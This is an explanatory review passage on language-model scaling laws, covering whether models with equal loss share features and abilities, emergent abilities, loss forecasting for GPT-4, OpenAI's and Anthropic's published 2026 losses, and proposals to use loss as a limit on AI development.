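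They found that the critical batch size also depends on the loss and not directly on model size. This is closer to an internal property, because it reflects how noisy the gradients are. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond some size the extra accuracy is hardly worth the extra text. Let S_min be the smallest number of steps in which a network could reach a given loss, using enormous batches, and E_min the smallest number of tokens, using tiny ones. The steps S and tokens E that a real run needs are related by

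(S/S_min − 1) · (E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, the minimum number of tokens divided by the minimum number of steps. A run with this batch size takes twice the minimum of each. A run with batches ten times larger takes 1.1 times the minimum steps but 11 times the minimum tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues measured the critical batch size of two models at a range of losses, and both followed roughly the same curve:

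B_crit = 2 × 10⁸ / L^4.76 tokens

This formula gives a critical batch size of about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 nats and 1.1 million at 3 nats. Combined with the scaling law for compute, it implies that the critical batch size grows as C^0.24, where C is compute, so a law for loss leads to a law for something inside training. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from two models, and the team had little confidence in the formula far outside the losses they had measured. Two networks with equally noisy gradients could still have quite different features.

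### Models of different sizes at the same perplexity

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared token-by-token predictions from checkpoints of OPT, a family of openly released models. The six models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and had all trained on the same 300 billion tokens with the same tokenizer. For each token in a validation sample, the team checked whether its perplexity was falling, rising or level over the rest of training. About 60% of tokens fitted one of these patterns.

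After a tenth of its training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had stopped getting better at predicting some tokens, mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation. The larger models had also stopped improving on these tokens by that point, but smaller models were still improving on tokens that had levelled off in the largest one. The 1.3-billion-parameter model got steadily worse at predicting some other tokens, while larger models got worse at them and then recovered. When the team plotted these changes against overall perplexity, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped. The team concluded that models of all sizes learn the same things in the same order, and that perplexity measures how far each model has progressed.

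Xia and colleagues also found an exception by looking for text that small models predict better than large ones. They generated it by subtracting a 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from those of the 125-million-parameter model. The results were grammatical but made little sense. In one, the narrator wakes a sleeping husband and discovers that the narrator is still asleep. At first, models of every size got better at predicting such text. The smallest stayed at that stage, while the larger ones later gave it lower probabilities. Xia and colleagues accept that models with the same perplexity therefore do not have quite the same distribution over texts.

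### Predicting test scores from loss

The same study tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two worked examples before each question. Average accuracy followed nearly the same curve for all model sizes when plotted against perplexity, but different curves when plotted against training tokens or compute.

To study this question, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and another 28, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. On 12 sets of test questions, models with the same loss got about the same score regardless of size.

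On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems in each language, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to climb. None of the 28 smaller runs clearly rose above guessing on these four sets, so the evidence that models of different sizes share this threshold comes from only three runs.

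Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, turned the relationship into a forecasting formula. They trained 104 models on three collections of web text and fitted the average error rate on 17 tasks as

error = p − k · e^(−gL)

where p, k and g are constants. Combined with a scaling law for L, this predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from runs that used a twentieth of the compute. The prediction was off by 0.05%, 0.14% or 2.94% of the true error rate, depending on the training text. The smallest figure owes something to luck, since leaving one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised it to 10.6%.

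Performance on single tasks was much harder to predict. For HellaSwag, in which the model picks a plausible continuation of a description, the predictions were off by 26% to 82%. These errors don't prove that models with equal loss can differ in individual abilities, because the formula might extrapolate badly. Gadre and colleagues also chose the 17 tasks because a small model could already do them better than chance, which excludes the kind of task on which Du and colleagues saw a threshold.

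### Equal loss with different internal features

These studies compare outputs, but Hong Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared what networks with equal loss contain. (This is not the group behind the softmax theory.) They generated text from an artificial grammar so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196 nats. Their transformers predicted a hidden token from the text on both sides, instead of the next token.

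They trained one network normally and another of the same design with an additional objective, meant to make its internal vectors less useful for other tasks without raising the loss. They also considered an idealised lookup table that gives exactly the right probabilities and represents nothing else. To compare the internals, they froze each model and trained a simple linear classifier on its vectors to recover grammatical categories that the text does not show directly. Tasks A and B concern different positions in the sentence structure:

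| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest loss and the least useful representation. Even with normal training, the classifiers' accuracy kept improving after the loss had levelled off. Larger networks also did 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points better than smaller ones with almost the same loss on three kinds of artificial text.

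Liu and colleagues attributed the differences to how sharply the loss surface curves around the final weights. The trace of the Hessian, their measure of this curvature, was 8.0 for the normal network and 19.3 for the one with the harmful objective. They proved that, once a network reaches a minimum, gradient noise slowly moves it towards flatter parts of that minimum.

Suppose a network must predict one hidden bracket in a sequence with equal numbers of left and right brackets. It can do this with two neurons that count the difference between left and right, or with many random neurons whose outputs happen to combine correctly. Both solutions reach the minimum loss, but the counting solution is flatter, and only its features are suited to measuring how unbalanced a new sequence is.

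Liu and colleagues' experiments show that models with the same loss can differ internally, but the networks they tested were close to the lowest possible loss, where many different solutions have the same loss. Du and colleagues object that large language models are far from that point. Du and colleagues also tested models only by prompting, whereas Liu and colleagues trained a new component on top of each network, which makes internal differences easier to detect.

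Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Their networks take a pixel's position and output its colour, so a single picture shows a network's response to every possible input. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred images by choosing among variants. The researchers trained another by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The outputs matched, so any measure of loss would be the same for both.

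Each neuron's activity can also be displayed as a picture, and these pictures were very different in the two networks. The bred network had largely separate components for separate aspects of the image. In the trained one, the information for a single aspect was split into redundant pieces and mixed with information about unrelated aspects. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large language models have the same defect. Their two networks came from entirely different search methods, so the result doesn't show how much two ordinary training runs would differ.

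### Longer training and fine-tuning

Differences that don't show up in the loss can matter when developers train a model further. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B after 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens. The later checkpoint did better on the tests they used. But after both were trained in the same way to follow instructions, it did 3% worse than the earlier one on AlpacaEval, which tests this skill, and 2% worse on a set of science questions.

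The learning rate differed between those checkpoints, so the team repeated the comparison with models of 15 to 90 million parameters, each trained until its learning rate reached zero. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. With enough training, this growing sensitivity outweighed the gains from training further, so models trained for longer had higher perplexity after the noise was added.

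In the comparison by Springer and colleagues, the models trained for longer also had lower losses, so the loss might still determine sensitivity, with sensitivity simply increasing as the loss falls. One result that counts against this is that a model with 7 billion parameters showed no such deterioration up to 3 trillion tokens, though it should have a lower loss than OLMo-1B after the same amount of text. Fine-tuning small and large checkpoints with equal losses would be a cleaner test.

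The results also appear to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues. Adding noise with a small variance s² to every weight raises the loss by about s²/2 times the trace of the Hessian, so the two teams measured closely related properties. With longer training, the networks in the grammar experiments became flatter, but those of Springer and colleagues became more sensitive. This may be because the grammar networks had nearly reached their minimum loss, while the others were still improving on real text. A single curve relating loss to sensitivity seems unlikely to fit both.

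### What the average leaves out

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how much better they could predict test scores by using more information than the average loss. They trained a small network to forecast a language model's accuracy over the last four fifths of its training run. The network's input was the language model's accuracies so far and the probabilities it gave to 256,000 individual validation tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which converts average loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, had an error of 3.56 points, even though they gave it the true later losses.

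Most of the improvement came from the past accuracies. Weighted by the number of tasks (MMLU accounts for 57 of the 66), the published error was about 2.1 points for a version of the network that received no losses and about 2.2 for one that received average probabilities. The token-level probabilities removed only another tenth of a point overall, though on HellaSwag they reduced the error from 0.92 to 0.51. The study is good evidence that models with the same average loss can later perform differently, and weaker evidence that token losses are the best way to tell them apart.

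### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of their examples was modular arithmetic, where accuracy suddenly began to rise once training compute passed about 10²² operations, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

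Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring could cause the jumps, as in the earlier example of a model that must get ten tokens right. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that all-or-nothing scores jump while the underlying token probabilities improve smoothly.

The checkpoint studies support both sides. Xia and colleagues found that tasks on which accuracy jumped from one finished model to the next improved smoothly over the course of training. Du and colleagues, however, rescored two of their exam sets with continuous measures, including the probability of the right answer, and the threshold at 2.2 nats remained. A threshold in loss would also explain why abilities seem to appear at a certain model size. With a fixed amount of data and L = E + (N₀/N)^a, a model falls below a loss of h when its size exceeds

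N = N₀ / (h − E)^(1/a)

The scaling law supplies every quantity in this formula except h, which one can find only by testing models on the task.

Chance can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models of each size on addition, varying only the random seed, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models formed two groups, one that did well and one that did poorly. With only one model per size, the trend can look smooth or abrupt depending on which group each model falls into.

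The dispute was still open in 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, and part of Barez, Wu and colleagues' survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), covers how to detect transitions and find internal signs that precede them. The choice of metric explains some jumps, but not the threshold that remained under continuous scoring or the formation of induction heads.

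A smooth loss curve is compatible with either answer. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) separated changes in loss by the direction in which the weights moved, then grouped examples whose losses changed together. In both arithmetic and English text, some groups improved suddenly in ways that were not visible in the average loss.

### When loss is a good stand-in

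Loss works best as a stand-in for internal state when models share their training text, tokenizer, architecture and optimiser, and differ only in size and training length. The OPT models and those of Du and colleagues nearly meet these conditions. Even then, loss is only a good stand-in for behaviour averaged over many tokens or tasks, because a rare skill has little effect on the loss and may depend on the random seed.

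The loss is much less informative when the data or architecture changes. When Hu and colleagues applied the S-shaped curves to model families with different training text and designs, the errors were about four times as large as for a new random seed. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compared Pythia with Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that do not use standard attention, all trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Their internal representations became more alike as the models grew, but Pythia was 30 and 35 percentage points better than the other two at retrieving a fact from earlier in a passage. The study matched the models by size, not loss, so unequal losses may account for part of the gap.

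How a model reaches a given loss can also affect its internal representations. In *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), networks trained first on part of an artificial grammar and then on the whole grammar developed different internal representations from networks trained on the whole grammar throughout, although the total amount of training was the same. Pretraining loss also does not show what later training adds, so OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 could have similar pretraining losses but different capabilities.

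Even under the best conditions, the evidence that models with the same loss are alike comes almost entirely from their predictions and test scores. Some internal changes seem to depend on the amount of training rather than on loss. In Mircea and colleagues' experiments, the training curves of models of different sizes bent after similar numbers of steps, but at quite different losses. Induction heads likewise formed after similar amounts of text in models of very different sizes, and so probably at different losses. A direct test would compare checkpoints from models of several sizes in one family, matched once by loss and once by tokens seen, to find which match gives more similar features and circuits.

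## What can be forecast without knowing the mechanism

A developer can predict the loss of a planned model without knowing what features or circuits it will contain. The usual method is to train a series of small models, fit

L(C) = E + A/C^p

to their losses, and put the planned compute C into the formula. The irreducible loss E, the coefficient A and the exponent p all come from the small runs. The prediction holds if the large run uses the same training recipe as the small ones, or adjusts it by the same rule, and if nothing new starts to limit the loss at the larger scale.

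### The GPT-4 prediction

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast made with this method. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, then predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which it had excluded from the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the predicted value. This was a long extrapolation. With the exponent of 0.178 implied by Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla data, 10,000 times the compute would remove about four fifths of the reducible loss.

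The GPT-4 Technical Report offers no theory of what the model learned, and OpenAI did not need one to predict its loss. Predictions of the model's abilities were less reliable. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, OpenAI assumed that the average of −ln(pass rate) follows a power law in compute, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. This worked for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. In another task, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of whether it paid off. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

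Even with a fixed recipe, a forecast can fail if part of the recipe stops working at larger scale. The data must still contain unlearned patterns that occur often enough to learn. The activations and gradients must keep a workable size as the network gets wider and deeper, the optimiser's settings must suit the larger network, and the hardware must run for months without corrupting the result. If any of these conditions fails, the loss ends up above the line, and there may be no sign of the problem in the small runs. Flaws in the small runs can also be misleading, such as the long warmup that distorted Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of the best model size.

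The GPT-4 result is compatible with Mlodozeniec and Frei's finding that equally good fits can differ by a factor of 14 or more in the compute they predict for a given loss, because the curve is so flat. With the refitted constants, a model with Chinchilla's compute has a reducible loss of about 0.156 nats. Lowering the loss by 0.02 nats takes 2.2 times the compute, and lowering it by 0.05 takes almost nine times. A small error in the predicted loss therefore corresponds to a large error in the predicted compute. Scaling laws predict what loss a run will reach much better than they predict when a run will reach a given loss, and forecasters of AI progress usually ask about the latter.

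### What steady scaling predicts over time

With Chinchilla's original exponents, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%, and with the refitted ones by 34%. Starting from Chinchilla's own compute, the refit gives:

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss (nats) | Drop from the row above (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.156 | |
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.023 |

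Forecasting the loss over time also requires knowing how fast compute grows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At this rate, compute grows tenfold every 1.4 years and the reducible loss falls by a quarter each year. The loss would drop by 0.039, 0.029 and 0.022 nats in the first three years.

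If the recipe is fixed and compute grows steadily, a plot of loss against date gets flatter. The loss can fall faster and faster only if compute grows at an increasing rate or developers improve the recipe.

### OpenAI's published losses

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of 13 OpenAI base models (models before reinforcement learning) since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and later models have gone below 0.8. These values are lower than Chinchilla's irreducible loss of 1.69 because code is more predictable than most writing.

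The same summary reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The mathematical results are an observation, but the further abilities are a forecast that cannot be derived from a scaling law alone. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

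METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the trend two days later. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted loss against release date with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.

The first slope describes the early models poorly. The first line falls by only about 0.07 nats between late 2022 and February 2026, while the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone was 0.08, so most of the early improvement came in one step. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining then hardly improved until after GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years after GPT-4. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about the same as GPT-5.5, although Epoch AI lists their release dates as February 2025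 and April 2026.

The ratio of the two slopes is also sensitive to the first slope, because that slope is small. If the first slope were 0.035 instead of 0.022, the second would be 4.5 times as steep, and if it were 0.016, the second would be nearly ten times as steep. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The acceleration is large across this range, but its exact size is uncertain.

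Some of the apparent change could come from the measurement. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Progress around that time would then look smaller than it was, and the later acceleration sharper. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

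Ord has also pointed out that recent models train on more code, which could lower their loss on code without making them better at predicting other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found little sign of this in openly available models. Their losses on web text, code and miscellaneous data were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly depended on which of these losses he used. This makes the objection less worrying, but settling it would require testing OpenAI's models on other kinds of text.

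### Several causes for one slope

Cotra and Denain's plot has release date on its horizontal axis, whereas a scaling law needs compute. The models also came from different recipes. Suppose, as a simplification, that a better recipe has the same effect as multiplying compute by some factor k. The loss at time t is then

L(t) = E + A / (k(t) · C(t))^p

and the rate at which it falls is

−dL/dt = p · (L − E) · (growth rate of C + growth rate of k)

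where the growth rates are those of the natural logarithms. The published data give only the left-hand side. The same fall could come from more compute, a better recipe or any mixture of the two. The estimated size of the combined improvement also depends on the irreducible loss E, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code.

The table below shows how much E matters. It assumes a loss of 0.90 at the start of the year and borrows the exponent of 0.178 from the Chinchilla refit, though the exponent for OpenAI's code may differ. The last two columns give the factor by which k · C would have to grow in one year:

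| Assumed irreducible loss | For a fall of 0.022 nats | For a fall of 0.156 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 62 |

If the irreducible loss were 0.3, the fast decline of 2026 would require little more than the industry's usual fivefold annual growth in compute. If it were 0.6, the decline would require a far greater increase in compute or a much better recipe. The slow decline before 2026 is more surprising, because it would mean that compute and recipe together improved by at most about 50% a year. That would make sense if OpenAI had hardly scaled up pretraining in those years.

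A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), makes this argument from other evidence in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, it is common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs last three to four months, and about five to six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. That gap is enough time for OpenAI to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research and then scale up in a few steps, possibly with overlapping runs, using computing power it already had. gw does not claim that this definitely happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

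The main rival explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up research on pretraining. Pachocki thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the recent one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. On gw's account, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare compute. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the decline could stay fast or get faster. Less than a year of data after the break is too little to tell which explanation is right.

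The acceleration does not refute the scaling laws either, because each describes models trained with one recipe. Each of OpenAI's recipes could have its own smooth power law while the line through the released models bends sharply. Raschka, who takes the data as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. On such a plot, models that were only larger would lie near the old curve, and models with a better recipe would lie below it. Determining whether people or AI systems came up with the better recipe would still require OpenAI's research records.

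### Anthropic's losses

Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's losses on 4 December, and they also fall over time. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so one can compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels.

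This gives gw's explanation some support. If the break comes mainly from a delayed scale-up, it should be sharpest at the company that had stalled. If it came only from AI assistance, and both companies had similar assistance, their breaks should be more alike. But Anthropic's loss may also have accelerated, which OpenAI's backlog cannot explain. Two companies are also too few for a firm conclusion.

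### Equal losses and unequal scores

Forecasters usually care about what models can do, which they often measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. This score can rise substantially even when pretraining loss stays about the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 roughly the same pretraining loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

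The scores in Epoch AI's own table are slightly different. The three versions of GPT-4o score between 128.8 and 129.4, and o3 scores 147.1 (90% confidence interval 145.3 to 148.5), so the gap is about 18 points instead of 22. Epoch AI may have recalculated the index since the other figures were recorded. Even the smaller gap equals more than a year of progress at the frontier, where the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

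Reasoning models such as o3 write out intermediate steps before they answer, which can help them solve a problem but does not lower the pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning is probably not the only cause of the higher scores. Epoch AI points out that, within the same few months, developers also began using much more compute to run their models and having them produce reasoning tokens. Three of the measures it studied accelerated around then. A fourth, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, did not. WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

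The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but the ECI and METR's capability index showed no matching break. Techkoll describes a possible explanation, published on 5 December by three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich. They suggest that models also differ in how efficiently they use many output tokens, and that progress here can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. If the balance between the two kinds of progress has varied among OpenAI's models, the loss and the scores need not start improving faster at the same time. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note, which has had less review than its reports.

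Ivanov estimated how much scores improve when loss stays the same. He took 19 openly available reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He then fitted

ECI = a + b · (log-perplexity of the base model) + c · (release date)

after adjusting the losses for different tokenizers. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.90, and c was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so about 52% of their rate of progress remained at a fixed loss. In this estimate, release date stands for every improvement that does not show up in the loss, including better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. With only 19 models, the estimate is rough, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the strongest closed models.

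### Loss as a limit on AI development

These figures matter for Pachocki's proposal to control the pace of AI development, in which AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. One advantage of loss is that it is a single number companies already measure. Another is that it captures improvements in the training recipe that a limit on compute would miss. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers loss to compute for this reason, but is not sure it is the right measure.

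Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, because large-scale reinforcement learning has raised their scores with almost no change in loss. It is also easy to game. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, though it could be very capable. Companies could look for less obvious ways to raise the measured loss without giving up much ability.

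The remaining drawback is that a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Lorica notes has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. If they applied all these improvements at once when the limit rose, the loss might drop as suddenly as gw thinks OpenAI's did after its two-year stall.

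If Ivanov's estimate holds for closed models, a complete freeze on loss would leave progress at roughly half its current speed, with a range of 35% to 75%. But his data come from a period without any limit. Under a limit, companies would move people and computing power from pretraining to other methods, which could make those methods improve faster than before. Those methods could also reach diminishing returns sooner. Ivanov still thinks halving the speed might be worthwhile.

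### When a trend will break

Forecasts that extend a trend have been accurate over limited periods. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss without any theory of learning, and the best ECI score rose along a nearly straight line for two years. But the same method would have missed both recent breaks in trend. Before reasoning models, the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year. Extending that trend from September 2024 would have given a forecast gain of 12 points over two years, but the actual trend gave 28. Extending OpenAI's earlier loss trend from February to November 2026 would have given a forecast fall of 0.017 nats instead of about 0.12.

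Critics of this method argue that predicting how long a trend will last requires knowing what produces it. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's capability data, which most people read as exponential growth, and concedes that data alone cannot rule out either shape. The two are hard to distinguish early on because a standard S-curve that has reached a given fraction of its ceiling lies below the matching exponential by that same fraction. At 2% of the ceiling the gap is 2%, far too small to detect in noisy scores, and at 10% it is still only 10%. The paper therefore adds a theoretical model in which the recent gains look exponential because developers added reasoning to base models. Such a model can give a reason to expect a slowdown, but that reason is only as good as the model's assumptions.

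Most of the breaks discussed here had causes outside the network, such as a change in training method or a delay in scaling up. nostalgebraist gives another example in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). The industry-wide ECI trend sped up in 2024 because OpenAI's did, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's trend steepened once, by a factor of about two, and Anthropic's break might come from the same shift to reinforcement learning that OpenAI made a year earlier. A forecaster who knew the companies' plans could have anticipated much of this without knowing anything about features or circuits.

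Knowing the internal mechanism becomes useful when developers must work outside the conditions under which they fitted the law, such as when they run short of new text. Liu and Gore expect repeated passes over old text to help much more than theories based on rare patterns predict. Chinchilla's formula gives the same forecast whichever explanation is right as long as every token is new, but it gives no reliable forecast once the new text runs out.
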